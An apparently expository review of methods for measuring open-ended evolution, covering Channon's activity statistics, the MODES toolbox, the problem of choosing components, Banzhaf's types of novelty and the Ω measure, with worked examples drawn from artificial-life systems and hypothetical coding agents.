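A component with no effect on survival should gain and lose units equally often, so the lowest counter in a run indicates how far luck can move a counter in either direction. The lowest value in each of the 20 new runs was above −30, so Channon treated a component as significant once its counter reached +30, and counted it as new only at that moment. In a typical run, total, mean and median activity all kept growing, and new activity was positive. Five runs were exceptions. In three, the population almost died out, and in the other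 two, it stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

Channon also considered a version of Geb with random selection, whose corrected counters would wander up and down with no preferred direction. The record high of a simple random walk also keeps growing, but only at roughly the rate of √t, which is too slow to meet the strict 1998 criterion.

In 2005, Stout and Spector tried to get systems that nobody would intuitively call lifelike to pass the test. Channon reports that they tried populations evolving by drift, with fixed fitness functions, and with fitness functions that changed at regular intervals, and that none qualified as unbounded. Systems with simple fitness functions seemed to face a trade-off between producing innovations and keeping them. The failure of these systems to pass arguably supports the test more than Geb's success does, since nobody knew independently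 whether Geb ought to pass.

### When components persist because nothing replaces them

Selection may preserve a component indefinitely because every available alternative is worse, which biologists call stabilizing selection. The component's age counter then rises just as fast as that of a component that has only recently proved useful. Subtracting the shadow's activity doesn't correct for this, because random selection in the shadow soon loses the component, leaving the real run with an apparent surplus of activity.

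Channon's median solves this problem only if the components that never change are a minority. For example, a system might have three components that never change and two that it replaces every ten steps, so those two are typically about five steps old.

| Step | Ages of the five components | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100, 100, 100, 5, 5 | 62 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 5, 5 | 602 | 1,000 |

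Both statistics pass the 1998 criterion, because the median divided by t is 1 and the mean divided by t approaches 0.6. If the short-lived components last just long enough to count as significant, new activity is also positive, and the system qualifies as unbounded. But most of its components never change, and the rest may be cycling between a few old forms. With only one permanent component, the median would stay near 5, while the mean would still reach 204 by step 1,000.

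Dolson and colleagues make the same objection, noting that the median can be misleading once 51% of components are under stabilizing selection. A lower percentile would have the same problem, only at a different share of permanent components. They suggest checking how much the population is actually changing, which the change measure in their MODES toolbox records.

Channon defends Geb by arguing that long-lived genes do not imply a static ecosystem, since humans still share many genes with mice, flies and even plants. New forms can indeed build on an old core of genes, but the median is the same whether or not they do.

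The test can also err in the opposite direction. If a system replaces every component with a better one every hundred steps, its ages remain bounded. Unless its diversity grows, it can never qualify as unbounded, however much it improves. The coding agent with four tools could keep improving all of them and still fail. To deal with this problem, Maley suggested counting components that are already common while still young:

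A_new(t) = #{i : pᵢ(t) > p₀ and aᵢ(t) < k₀}

Here pᵢ(t) is the number of copies of component i, and comparison with a shadow sets the thresholds p₀ and k₀. This version detects rapid spread, so a component can count as a success even if something better soon replaces it.

### The extended classes

*Towards a Comparison of Evolutionary Creativity in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Skusa and Bedau, 2003) added a class for systems with unbounded activity but no new components. Dolson and colleagues call this class "uncreative" and combine it with Channon's subdivisions of the unbounded class. In their numbering, bounded systems move from class 2 in the 1998 scheme to class 3, and unbounded systems move from class 3 to class 4. They also use the median instead of the mean.

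| Class | Median activity | New activity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | zero | zero | bounded |
| 2: uncreative | unbounded | zero | bounded |
| 3: bounded | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 4a: unbounded through diversity | bounded | positive | unbounded |
| 4b: unbounded through persistence | unbounded | positive | bounded |
| 4c: unbounded through both | unbounded | positive | unbounded |

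Geb's test results put it in class 4b. The system with five components would also be in class 4b, or in class 2 if its short-lived components never became significant. An aging component is not enough for class 2, because its activity must also exceed the shadow's. Echo had only one aging genotype, and its activity did not exceed the shadow's.

Channon's earlier scheme put every system without new activity in class 1. The separate class seems more useful because it distinguishes systems that selectively preserve what they already have from those in which selection has no effect.

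### Channon's five-step procedure

Workshops on open-ended evolution later produced a set of categories known as the Tokyo types. Type 1 is the ongoing generation of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. In 2024, Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, combined the existing tests into five steps:

1. Compute total activity without a shadow, and stop if it is bounded.
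2. Build a shadow, reset it regularly, and correct each component's counter.
3. Check that new activity remains positive and that corrected total and median activity are unbounded.
4. Check whether diversity and complexity keep rising as the system's physical limits are relaxed.
5. Determine how fast they rise.

The procedure counts an entity as an interesting new kind if it contains a newly significant component. Channon acknowledges that this misses anything that is interesting but not advantageous. By his count, only three self-contained systems had passed the first step: the biosphere, Geb and Pichler's computational ecosystem. Geb was the only artificial system to have passed the third step.

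de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied the first three steps to the Tree of Life Simulation. Its agents eat one another on a grid of 50 by 50 cells and pass on traits such as speed, lifespan and energy capacity. The components were individual trait values, such as a speed of 3. In 20 runs of two million steps, total activity looked unbounded in eight, bounded in four and unclear in eight.

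With the shadow, none of the 20 runs passed. New activity was mostly zero, and corrected total and median activity fell below zero. The eight apparent successes at the first step therefore provided no evidence of adaptation. de Pinho and Sinapayen classified the curves by eye, which they describe as a limitation. They also suggest that the result might differ if the components were individuals or species. A trait value is an awkward component because mutation can easily recreate one that has disappeared. Under Channon's formula, a recreated value resumes its old count, including any deficit built up while it existed only in the shadow.

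### How results scale with system size

Physical limits cap diversity in any system, so the fourth step uses David Ackley's idea of indefinite scalability. When diversity reaches a ceiling, the experimenter relaxes the physical limits and checks whether diversity rises to a higher ceiling. The experimenter then repeats this, but the result holds only for the system sizes tested.

*Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019) tested whether complexity keeps growing in Geb's simulated world by varying the world's side length from 10 to 80 squares and the maximum number of neurons per agent from 20 to 160. Channon ran each combination 20 times and measured an agent's complexity by counting the different genes its neural development used. The complexity of the most complex agents appeared to approach a ceiling when he raised only one limit, but it kept increasing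 over the whole range tested when he raised both together.

However, complexity grew only logarithmically. Each time Channon doubled both limits, the maximum rose by roughly two genes. He calculated that a world with sides of 80 million squares could hold 6.4 quadrillion agents, but if the trend continued, the most complex agent would use only about 53 genes, compared with about 16 at the largest size he tested. Humans, mice and the worm *C. elegans* each have around 20,000 protein-coding genes. At Geb's rate, reaching that number would take more than 10,000 further doublings. Geb's complexity may have no upper limit in principle, but greater size alone could not bring it close to that of animals. Channon calls faster growth in complexity the grand challenge for this type of open-endedness.

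A similar test for self-modifying AI agents is only a proposal. The limits might include the number of tools an agent can keep, the size of its archive and its computing budget. An experimenter would run the agent until the number of useful tools leveled off, then double the limits and run it again. Results from Geb suggest raising the limits together as well as separately, because a plateau that persists after one limit is raised may be due to another.

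## Measuring change, novelty, complexity and ecology with MODES

The tests for unbounded activity classify a whole system, so they are little help to a researcher who wants to know whether doubling a system's mutation rate made it more open-ended. Dolson and colleagues built the MODES toolbox (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) for such comparisons. It produces four numbers at each time point: change, novelty, complexity and ecology (a measure of diversity). Dolson and colleagues described all four in words in a 2018 preprint and added equations for change, novelty and ecology in the 2019 journal version. They left the remaining hallmark, transitions to new kinds of individual, for others to add.

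### Finding the components that persist

MODES first applies a persistence filter, which discards most of the population. At a chosen generation, A, the program gives every organism its own lineage label. Offspring inherit their parent's label for the next t generations, where t is the filter length. At generation A + t, the program keeps only the organisms from generation A whose labels are still present in the population.

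Suppose t is 50 and a population has five organisms at generation 100, labeled 1 to 5. If every organism alive at generation 150 carries label 2 or label 4, organisms 2 and 4 pass. Their genotypes from generation 100 count even if mutation had replaced them by generation 110, because only the lineage has to survive.

At least one organism must pass unless the population dies out, because everything alive at generation 150 has an ancestor at generation 100. Passing the filter shows that an organism's lineage survived to generation 150, but not that its genotype was good.

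The next step reduces each persistent genome to its informative sites, the positions that affect fitness. The analysis removes one position at a time, or replaces it with a null instruction that does nothing, and measures fitness again. The position is informative if fitness falls, and probably isn't if fitness stays the same or rises. Avida needs null instructions because its programs can depend on how many instructions lie between two others, and a deletion would change that number. From then on, the component is the sequence of informative sites, so two programs that differ only in unused code count as the same component.

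For example, suppose a program has five instructions and a fitness of 10. Replacing them one at a time gives fitnesses of 6, 10, 10, 7 and 12, so only instructions 1 and 4 count as informative. But suppose instructions 2 and 3 do the same job, and replacing both at once lowers fitness to 5. Single replacements miss this because the remaining instruction still does the job. Dolson and colleagues acknowledge that a fragile program can therefore look more complex than a robust one with redundant instructions. Testing pairs would catch this case, but a program of 100 instructions has 4,950 pairs, and testing every possible combination is infeasible.

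### How long to wait

The right filter length depends on what it needs to remove. Harmful mutants usually disappear within a few generations, so a short filter is enough. Channon in effect used a filter of one generation as an extra check in his 2003 test of Geb. Neutral mutants can last much longer. Dolson and colleagues used coalescence theory to remove them, which describes how lineages die out until all survivors descend from a single ancestor.

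A well-mixed asexual population of N individuals without selection takes 2N generations on average to descend entirely from one member of the starting population. (Dolson and colleagues call 2N the median, but in the standard model it is the mean, and the median is about 1.7N.) If t is longer than this process takes, only one organism passes the filter, the ancestor of the entire later population. If several still pass, something is probably keeping their lineages alive side by side, which Dolson and colleagues interpret as a sign of ecological interactions.

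The time varies widely from case to case. Under the standard model, a large neutral population has an average of about 2.4 surviving lineages after N generations. It still has more than one in about 39% of cases after 2N generations, and in about 5% after 4N. To get down to that 5% with 1,000 organisms, an investigator would have to wait 4,000 generations for each reading.

Selection usually shortens the wait, because the descendants of fitter organisms take over faster than they would under drift. Dolson and colleagues therefore expect fairly short filters to work in most systems. However, a filter of fixed length becomes stricter as selection strengthens, so a drop in the number of persistent components may reflect stronger competition rather than a shortage of novel mutations. Dolson and colleagues recommend measuring t in generations and keeping it consistent relative to population size.

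### The four measures

Let F be the set of components that pass the filter at the current time point, F′ the set that passed at the previous one, and S the set that passed at any earlier time point. Then:

change = #{c in F : c is not in F′}

novelty = #{c in F : c is not in S}

complexity = the largest number of informative sites in any c in F

ecology = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), over all c in F

Here p(c) is the share of the persistent population that has component c. The ecology formula is Shannon entropy, which rises with the number of components and with how evenly the population is spread among them.

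Suppose the persistent components at three successive time points are {P}, then {Q, R}, then {P, R}.

| Time point | Persistent components | Change | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | – | – |
| 2 | Q, R | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | P, R | 1 | 0 |

At the second time point, Q and R count as both change and novelty because they weren't in any earlier set. At the third, P counts as change because it was missing from the previous set, but not as novelty because it had appeared in an earlier one. If P makes up 75% of the last set and R 25%, ecology is 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. If P has six informative sites, Q has four and R has seven, complexity is 6, 7 and 7 at the three time points.

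The return of P is a simple case of cycling, which counts as change but not as novelty. The investigator has to sample often enough to detect it. If a population alternates between P and Q and the investigator samples once per full cycle, every sample looks the same and measured change is also zero.

The change metric counts components that appear but not those that disappear. If the set of components shrinks from {P, Q, R} to {P}, change is zero, but ecology falls from at most 1.58 bits to 0.

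Dolson and colleagues describe novelty as functionally equivalent to an older measure called new activity, and ecology as equivalent to diversity, but the paired measures can give quite different values. MODES counts each novel component once, whereas a component adds to new activity for as long as it stays in the window. Two components with shares of 99% and 1% have a diversity of 2 but an ecology of only 0.08 bits.

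Entropy also grows slowly with the number of components. When all components are equally common, increasing their number from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles the ecology score, from about 10 bits to about 20. A system whose number of components grew in proportion to time would meet the 1998 criterion for unbounded diversity, but its ecology score would not. Anyone placing a system in the older classes should therefore count its components too.

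### Tests on NK landscapes

Dolson and colleagues first tried the measures on NK landscapes, a standard way of assigning fitness to strings of N bits. Each bit makes a random contribution to fitness that depends on its own value and the values of the next K bits. With 20 bits and K = 3, flipping one bit alters 4 of the 20 contributions, so similar strings tend to have similar fitness. With K = 10, it alters 11, and the landscape has many separate peaks.

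The baseline had N = 20, K = 3 and a population of 200. Each bit had a 5% chance of mutating, which makes one mutation per offspring on average. Parents were the fitter of two organisms drawn at random. Eight variations changed one feature each:

- a more rugged landscape, with K = 10
- genomes of 100 bits, with the mutation rate per bit cut to 1% to keep one mutation per offspring
- a mutation rate of 0.5% or 10%
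- a population of 20 or 1,000
- an environment that switched between two landscapes every 500 generations
- fitness sharing, in which similar organisms lower one another's fitness

The filter length always equaled the population size. The table gives the main results at the end of the runs as differences from the baseline, measured in standard deviations (Glass's Δ). By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

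| Variation | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 10% | +0.80 | +0.3 | −2.6 | no increase |
| Population of 20 | +0.33 | no increase | −0.23 | no increase |
| Fitness sharing | +0.63 | no increase | described as lower | +0.91 |
| Genomes of 100 bits | no increase reported | no increase | much higher | no increase |

In the baseline, change ended close to zero, and all but one run had stopped producing novelty. Many evolutionary algorithms stagnate this way, with the population climbing a fitness peak and staying there. Complexity reached its maximum of 20 because flipping any single bit on a peak lowers fitness, which makes all 20 positions informative. This is also true of low peaks, so a score of 20 shows that some organism is on a peak but not how high the peak is. Genomes of 100 bits scored higher because they had more positions to count.

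The high mutation rate was the only variation that reliably kept producing novelty, and it also caused by far the largest fall in complexity. At that rate, only about 12% of offspring are exact copies of their parent, compared with 36% in the baseline, so a population has difficulty staying on a fitness peak it has found. Dolson and colleagues attribute the novelty to drift, which kept new lineages alive for longer than t. Novelty therefore rose in populations that were worse at keeping good genotypes, so a high novelty score should not count as adaptive innovation without further evidence. Even at the high mutation rate, novelty declined over time as the populations explored more of the roughly one million possible strings.

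Dolson and colleagues say the small populations changed more because they hold fewer genotypes at a time, so a genotype that arises is more likely to differ from those in the previous sample. But the filter for these populations lasted only 20 generations, compared with 200 in the baseline, which may also have let more short-lived genotypes through. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

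Fitness sharing raised change but did not significantly raise novelty (p = 0.333). Dolson and colleagues infer that the populations were cycling among genomes they had already discovered. This is plausible because a genotype loses fitness as it becomes common, which gives rarer ones a chance to return. In the switching environment, change jumped after each switch but soon fell back to baseline as the population settled.

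Fitness sharing was also the only variation that significantly raised ecology. Dolson and colleagues conclude that it does so at the expense of complexity, which makes sense if pressure to differ pushes organisms off fitness peaks. But the evidence for this trade-off is weak. They report no statistic for complexity under fitness sharing, and they write elsewhere that every variation except the high mutation rate and the small population reached maximal complexity fairly reliably.

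They also tested only one form of sharing, in which the penalty falls linearly to zero at a distance of 50. If distance means the number of differing bits, two 20-bit genomes can differ by at most 20. Even exact opposites would then compete 60% as strongly as identical copies, so genomes would gain fairly little by being different. Testing several thresholds would show whether the trade-off depends on the threshold.

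### Tests in Avida

In Avida, each run starts from one handwritten program that copies itself inefficiently and does nothing else. Dolson and colleagues used two environments. The empty one rewards only efficient copying. The other, called Logic-9, also gives extra computing time to programs that perform any nontrivial logical operation on one or two inputs. They ran each environment 30 times at each of three population sizes (500, 1,000 and 2,000). Offspring could land anywhere in the world, which speeds up coalescence.

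The empty environment has a single niche, so in theory either a fitter genotype takes over between two time points or the current one remains, and change should usually be 0 or 1. The results roughly agreed. With t equal to the population size, the confidence interval for mean change always included 1. Change also fell slightly over the runs, probably because improvements became harder to find.

To test the effect of the filter length, t, they ran the empty environment with t set to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 generations at every population size, and also 4,000 for the largest population. Longer filters let fewer components through, which lowered measured change. Change varied much more between runs when t was shorter than the population size, but raising t above the population size reduced this noise only slightly. A filter length equal to the population size therefore seems a reasonable default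 for populations under similar selection, though a population under weak selection might need a longer one.

Change was higher in Logic-9 and rose slightly with population size, especially early in the runs. Logic-9 also has a single niche, so a long enough filter should have brought change down to 1 or less there too. Dolson and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer environment, where several lineages can keep pace with one another for a long time before one wins. They call this an unexpected benefit of a short filter. The contrast between the two environments therefore depends partly on the filter length t, and might shrink or disappear if t were longer.

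Complexity differed more clearly between the environments. In the empty environment it rose quickly, then fell and leveled off, probably because shorter and simpler code copies itself faster. In Logic-9 it kept rising until the end of the runs, because programs need complex code to exploit the rewards. Earlier measurements of complexity in Avida showed the same pattern.

Novelty in Avida declined over time, but more slowly than on the NK landscapes. Its curve looked almost identical to the curve for change, so nearly everything that changed was new, which implies little cycling. This fits earlier evidence that fitness in Avida keeps increasing, because genotypes from early in a run could hardly compete if they reappeared. Ecology stayed low in every condition, though slightly higher than on the NK landscapes. Dolson and colleagues suspect this difference is noise from Avida's variable generation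 times.

These experiments are a sensible check because both systems were already well understood. Most results matched what Dolson and colleagues knew about them. The experiments provide less evidence about measuring ecology, because only one condition had more than one niche to detect.

### The persistence filter and the neutral shadow

The investigator subtracts the neutral shadow's activity from that of the real run, whereas the persistence filter only discards lineages that die out within t generations. The filter therefore keeps neutral mutants whose lineages survive by luck.

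| | Neutral shadow | Persistence filter |
|---|---|---|
| Removes | activity that random selection would also produce | components whose lineages die out within t generations |
| Leaves in | old components that selection preserves unchanged | neutral components with lucky descendants |
| Requires | a second run with every selective event made random | a wait of t generations and a record of ancestry |

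Dolson and colleagues regard the weaker filtering mainly as an advantage, because drift can be important in evolution. Their practical argument seems stronger. Building a shadow requires finding every point at which selection acts and replacing it with a random choice, which is hard in many systems, while the persistence filter requires only a record of who descended from whom.

Reducing genomes to informative sites corrects for some of what the filter lets through. If two genotypes differ only at positions that don't affect fitness, they count as the same component, so drifting from one to the other doesn't add to the change metric. But this step doesn't remove a slightly harmful genotype that survived by luck, as the results with high mutation rates suggest.

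MODES replaces evolutionary activity with change, so it cannot separate class 1 from class 2, or class 3 from class 4b, in the extended scheme. The classes in each pair differ only in median activity. Change can't be used to distinguish them because Dolson and colleagues found no useful way to classify it as bounded or unbounded.

MODES can, however, distinguish between systems within those classes. In class 2, for example, change is zero if selection keeps everything as it is, but positive if the population cycles between fixed states. MODES can also show whether the replacements are new in the earlier system of five components, three permanent and two replaced every ten steps, which passed the test for unbounded median activity. If that system were sampled every ten steps and the replacements descended from one another, change would be 2 out of 5 components. Novelty would be 2 if the replacements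 were always new and would fall to 0 if they were old components coming back.

Dolson and colleagues extend the class scheme to complexity by arguing that bounded activity should imply bounded complexity. This doesn't follow if activity is measured as age and the components are whole genotypes. A population could replace its genotype every hundred generations with one that has an additional informative site, so ages would stay bounded while complexity grew forever. It therefore seems safer to report complexity separately than to infer it from the class.

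The filter needs a manageable amount of memory, because the program can delete lineages with no living descendants and anything that died more than t generations ago. Measuring novelty takes more memory, because the program has to keep a record of every component that ever passed the filter. Dolson and colleagues recommend a Bloom filter, which stores a fixed-length row of bits instead of the components themselves. A formula turns each component into several positions in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. If any of a later component's bits is still 0, the component is certainly new. If all are already 1, it is probably old, although several other components may together have set those bits.

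The program can mistake a new component for an old one but never the reverse, which Dolson and colleagues call conservative. But the error rate rises as the row fills up. With 10 million bits and seven positions per component, the program would misclassify about 0.8% of new components after storing a million of them, and about 14% after two million. Novelty would then seem to decline in a long run even if it didn't, so the row has to be large enough for the whole run from the start.

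### Chromaria and later work

In *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros (2018) applied an early version of the MODES framework to Chromaria, a world of colorful creatures that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their coloring. A creature that settles becomes part of the environment, which changes where later creatures can settle. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions For Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) had already found that Chromaria stagnated when one of four proposed conditions was missing.

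Soros grouped the creatures into species by their color patterns and used the appearance of new species to assess change and novelty. She measured ecology by counting species and comparing pictures of the world over time, and complexity by counting the elements in the networks that control the creatures. She used these measures to test three conditions: creatures must meet a minimal requirement before they reproduce, new kinds of creature must create new ways of meeting it, and creatures must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.

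According to Dolson and colleagues, experiments that removed these conditions gave strong evidence that Chromaria needs all three for change and novelty. Other systems may not need them. Soros's numbers can't be compared with those from Avida, because she adapted the concepts to her own system and did not use the later formulas.

Dolson and colleagues also outlined how MODES could apply to the long-term experiment with *E. coli*, but did not calculate its four measures. Fitter variants have repeatedly taken over the experiment's populations, which points to continuing novelty. Some populations contain bacteria that live on what others release, and since each population started from a single ancestor, this ecology must have evolved during the experiment. Complexity is harder to measure in bacteria than in software, though Dolson and colleagues hoped that large-scale genome sequencing would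 make it possible.

Later publications seem to have cited MODES more often than they have applied it. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) cites it among attempts to define open-ended evolution, and *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists it among the more comprehensive metrics. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), a journal editorial, describes the MODES measures as estimates of how much evolutionary "space" is available to a system. This description claims more than the formulas support, because they count only what happened in a run. Novelty can fall to zero either because nothing new is possible or because the population is stuck on a fitness peak.

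*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* calls MODES ambitious but objects that it applies only to specific systems. The objection is partly right, because the persistence filter needs births and ancestry, and the recommended complexity measure needs parts that a researcher can remove one at a time. The formulas for change and novelty, however, work on any list of components.

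Self-modifying AI agents have both, so MODES could reasonably be applied to them. But because agents in an archive never die, every agent would pass the filter whatever the value of t. An investigator could instead keep only the agents that have a descendant among those added most recently.

Finding the informative parts would also take a lot of testing. For the invented coding agent with four tools and a benchmark of 100 tasks, removing each tool in turn would take 400 more task attempts for every agent that passed the filter. A single round might not be enough, because if the same agent's score varies by three tasks between runs, a tool that helps with only one or two could easily look uninformative.

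## Choosing what to count as a component

Activity statistics and the MODES measures both start from a list of components. An investigator has to decide what belongs on the list and when two entries count as the same component, and these decisions can change the result computed from the same log.

Suppose a coding agent has a search tool and an edit tool and goes through four versions. The agent rewrites the search tool in every version, but the tool always behaves identically. The edit tool keeps the same code, but from version 3 the agent also uses it to write tests. The table shows which components each version contains under three rules.

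| Version | By source text | By behavior | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search text 1, edit text | search, edit | finding code, changing code |
| 2 | search text 2, edit text | search, edit | finding code, changing code |
| 3 | search text 3, edit text | search, edit | finding code, changing code, writing tests |
| 4 | search text 4, edit text | search, edit | finding code, changing code, writing tests |
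| Novel components | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The totals include the components of version 1. If the investigator treats version 1 as the starting point, the totals fall to 3, 0 and 1. The agent produces something new in every version when judged by source text, has stagnated when judged by behavior, and innovated once when judged by purpose.

Activity statistics also differ. If each component gains one unit of activity per version, mean activity in version 4 is 2.5 when components are defined by source text, 4 when defined by behavior and about 3.3 when defined by purpose. Reducing each tool to its informative parts, as MODES does with genomes, would remove differences in unused code but would not resolve the discrepancy, because a rewrite also changes lines that the tool needs.

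### When two components are the same

Exact comparison of source text is easy to reproduce, but renaming one variable then creates a new component. Comparing behavior avoids this, although no general procedure can decide whether two programs give the same output for every possible input. An investigator instead runs both on a fixed set of test inputs and misses any difference that those inputs don't reveal. The investigator also has to decide whether speed is part of behavior, which determines whether the third search tool would count as new if it returned the same results ten times faster.

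A person or a language model has to label the purposes. Labeling both changing code and writing tests as "editing files" would give two purposes in the example instead of three.

Many investigators would rather allow small differences, but the number of components then depends on which earlier version each new version is compared with. Suppose two tools count as the same component if at most 10 of their 100 lines differ, and each edit changes five lines that no earlier edit has touched. If the investigator compares each version with the one before it, the tool is still the same component after 20 edits, when none of its original lines remain. If the comparison is with the first member of the current component, every third edit creates a new component, making seven in total, including the original. Investigators face the same choice when they apply a threshold to the distance between embeddings,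 which are lists of numbers that represent texts.

The level of analysis also matters, because one system could fall into different classes of long-term behavior at the genetic and phenotypic levels, as Bedau and colleagues noted. Their fossil analysis used families as a substitute for species, and they cited evidence that families reflect major trends lasting at least about five million years. But if new species replaced all the old ones within a family, the count would show one family growing older. De Pinho and Sinapayen counted only genes in their simulation, so their results don't settle what a count of species would show.

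### The emergence problem

A list of components drawn up in advance can also leave out kinds that don't exist yet. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this in 1998 and called it the emergence problem. Their statistics require the investigator to decide what the components are, so they can't directly register a new kind. If an investigator counts tools and the agent starts keeping written plans, the plans don't affect the count, however useful they become.

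Bedau and colleagues were unsure how serious the problem would be. It didn't affect their fossil data, because paleontologists had identified the relevant groups in hindsight. They also thought researchers usually understood artificial-life models well enough to choose suitable components. Even if researchers chose components at too low a level, they argued, a major innovation should leave traces there. Someone counting cell types, for example, would notice marked activity when multicellular life began. They saw no such traces in Echo and concluded that higher-level innovations were probably not occurring there.

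The argument works for multicellular life because bodies with specialized cells need new cell types. A count of cell types would show that something important had happened, but not that the cells had formed bodies.

Counting components may not work for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a fixed rule. Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Endedness*, point out that observers describe the running program using higher-level patterns such as gliders, which travel across the grid, while the underlying model still contains only live and dead cells. An investigator who counts cell states finds the same two components before and after the first glider appears. A programmer can write code that recognizes gliders, but only after anticipating them. Bedau and colleagues could reply that a glider is not an adaptation, because nothing in the Game of Life selects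 for it.

That reply would not cover a useful division of labor. Suppose two agents each make 50 searches and 50 edits a day. Later, one makes 100 searches and the other 100 edits, and together they solve more tasks. The pair still uses the same tools, each 100 times a day, so the change would appear only in a log of which agent made each call.

The argument from lower-level traces seems stronger for Echo than for language-model agents. Echo's agents interact according to their chromosomes, so a new way of interacting would usually require new chromosomes. Language-model agents can reorganize their work by talking to one another, without changing any of their tools.

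### Novelty relative to a model

*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) gives exact definitions of the three types of novelty that Banzhaf described at the York workshop. The definitions depend on two levels of description. A model describes a particular system, and a meta-model supplies the concepts for building models, much as a map's key lists the symbols the map can use.

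The last column of the table applies the definitions to the coding agent. In the model used there, each tool has a source text and at least one of two purposes, finding code or changing code. The meta-model contains only agents, tools and purposes.

| Type | Definition | Biological example | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | novelty within the model | a finch's beak gets larger | the search tool gets a new text |
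| Innovation | novelty that changes the model | an ecosystem gains a species | the agent starts writing tests |
| Emergence | novelty that changes the meta-model | single cells form a multicellular organism | agents form a team that acts as a unit |

Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence. Variation doesn't count, so an agent that only kept rewriting its search tool would not qualify. Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* builds on this scheme but also recognizes an exploratory kind of open-endedness, which roughly corresponds to continual variation. Researchers could therefore agree on the model and still disagree about whether the system is open-ended.

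Banzhaf and colleagues suggest combining their classification with the existing measures. An investigator would sort new components into the three types and measure the activity of each type separately. In the example, the investigator would count a single innovation and would not mistake the new search texts for innovations.

However, how an event is classified depends on the model. A species dying out is variation if the model keeps the species with a population of zero, but it can be innovation if the model drops the species. Banzhaf and colleagues also give the example of a storm, which is only a large-scale pattern in a model of the atmosphere. Once the storm meets the legal definition of a hurricane, a government treats it as an entity and releases reconstruction funds, and the resulting dykes and canals change the landscape.

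Emergence events will also be rare by definition, because only the first entity at a new level changes the meta-model. For example, the first team of agents would count as emergence, but a second team would count as innovation.

An innovation also counts as variation if the model already includes it, so someone who wrote the model after reading an agent's log could classify everything in the log as variation. To prevent this, the investigator would have to write down the model before the run and record every later revision.

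### Components that change function

Another objection is that activity statistics rely on an arbitrary choice of components and ignore that an unchanged component can acquire new functions or become obsolete. López-Díaz and colleagues make this argument in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*.

The edit tool gains a new function when the agent starts writing tests with it, but neither the tool's text nor its age shows this change. A counter based on age also misses obsolescence, because it keeps rising after the agent stops calling a tool.

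Counting how often a component is used solves the problem of obsolescence but can still miss a new function. Suppose the agent calls the edit tool ten times in each version. Before version 3, all ten calls change code, but from version 3 on, six change code and four write tests. The total is still ten, so the new function shows up only if the log records the purpose of each call.

The objection is therefore correct for any count that identifies components by their form alone, but activity statistics don't require this. An investigator could treat each combination of tool and purpose as a component, so that using the edit tool to write tests would start its own counter in version 3. The result then depends on how someone labels the purposes, which is a disadvantage, but the investigator can check the labels by having several people assign them independently.

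### Omega and Boolean networks

López-Díaz and colleagues propose a measure called Ω (omega) that does not require a list of components. They developed it on random Boolean networks, simple models of gene regulation in which every node is either on or off. A randomly chosen rule determines each node's next state from the states of a few other nodes. A network of N nodes has 2ᴺ possible states, so if its rules are fixed and all nodes update together, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. The repeated state or cycle of states is called an attractor, which biologists often interpret as a phenotype, such as a cell type.

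The measure is

Ω = lim (T → ∞) (1 / T²) × Σⱼ dⱼkⱼ

where kⱼ is the number of states in attractor j, dⱼ is the number of steps the network spends there, and T is the length of the run. Suppose a network spends 60 steps in an attractor of 4 states and then 40 steps in an attractor of 10 states. After these 100 steps, the value is (60 × 4 + 40 × 10) / 100² = 0.064. If the network stays in the larger attractor for another 100 steps, the value falls to 0.041, and it keeps falling until the network finds something else. A network that jumps at random and never stays anywhere also tends to zero, so Ω is meant to exclude both stagnation and noise.

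López-Díaz and colleagues simulated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes at each of 18 levels of connectivity, running each network for a million steps. They compared ordinary networks with several kinds whose rules could change or depended on context. Ordinary networks scored close to zero at every level of connectivity.

When all nodes updated together, networks that switched at random between two sets of rules scored highest at low and medium connectivity. At high connectivity, networks with "modal" rules scored highest. Under these rules, a node's output can depend on whether any or all of certain other nodes are on. In a second set of simulations, the number of inputs varied more between nodes, and random groups of nodes updated at each step. Networks that switched between sets of rules then scored close to zero, while those with modal rules still scored highest at high connectivity. López-Díaz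 and colleagues compared only the best settings for each mechanism, which favors mechanisms with more settings to adjust.

They acknowledge that the formula's limit is zero for any network with a fixed, finite number of states, because the sum can't exceed 2ᴺ × T. They therefore use the value after a finite number of steps and describe it as a measure of recurrence. But a network that repeats a single cycle of 400,000 states throughout a million-step run would score 0.4, even though an open-ended system must not repeat itself this way.

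They also claim that Ω grows without limit as the number of attractors does. But their derivation gives only an upper bound, and in their example of random jumps, they treat every step as a new attractor and still get a score that tends to zero.

A more serious concern is that the published procedure for finding attractors can overstate the length of a cycle. If a network returns to an old state after visiting a new one, the procedure records the time since the old state first appeared as the cycle length. Suppose a network alternates between two states for 1,000 steps, visits one new state, then alternates between the original two for another 1,000 steps. Its cycle has two states, but the procedure can record a length of 1,001, which gives a score of about 0.25 instead of 0.001. If the simulations followed the procedure as published, returning to old behavior could raise a network's score.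 Networks that switch back and forth between two sets of rules would have many opportunities to do this.

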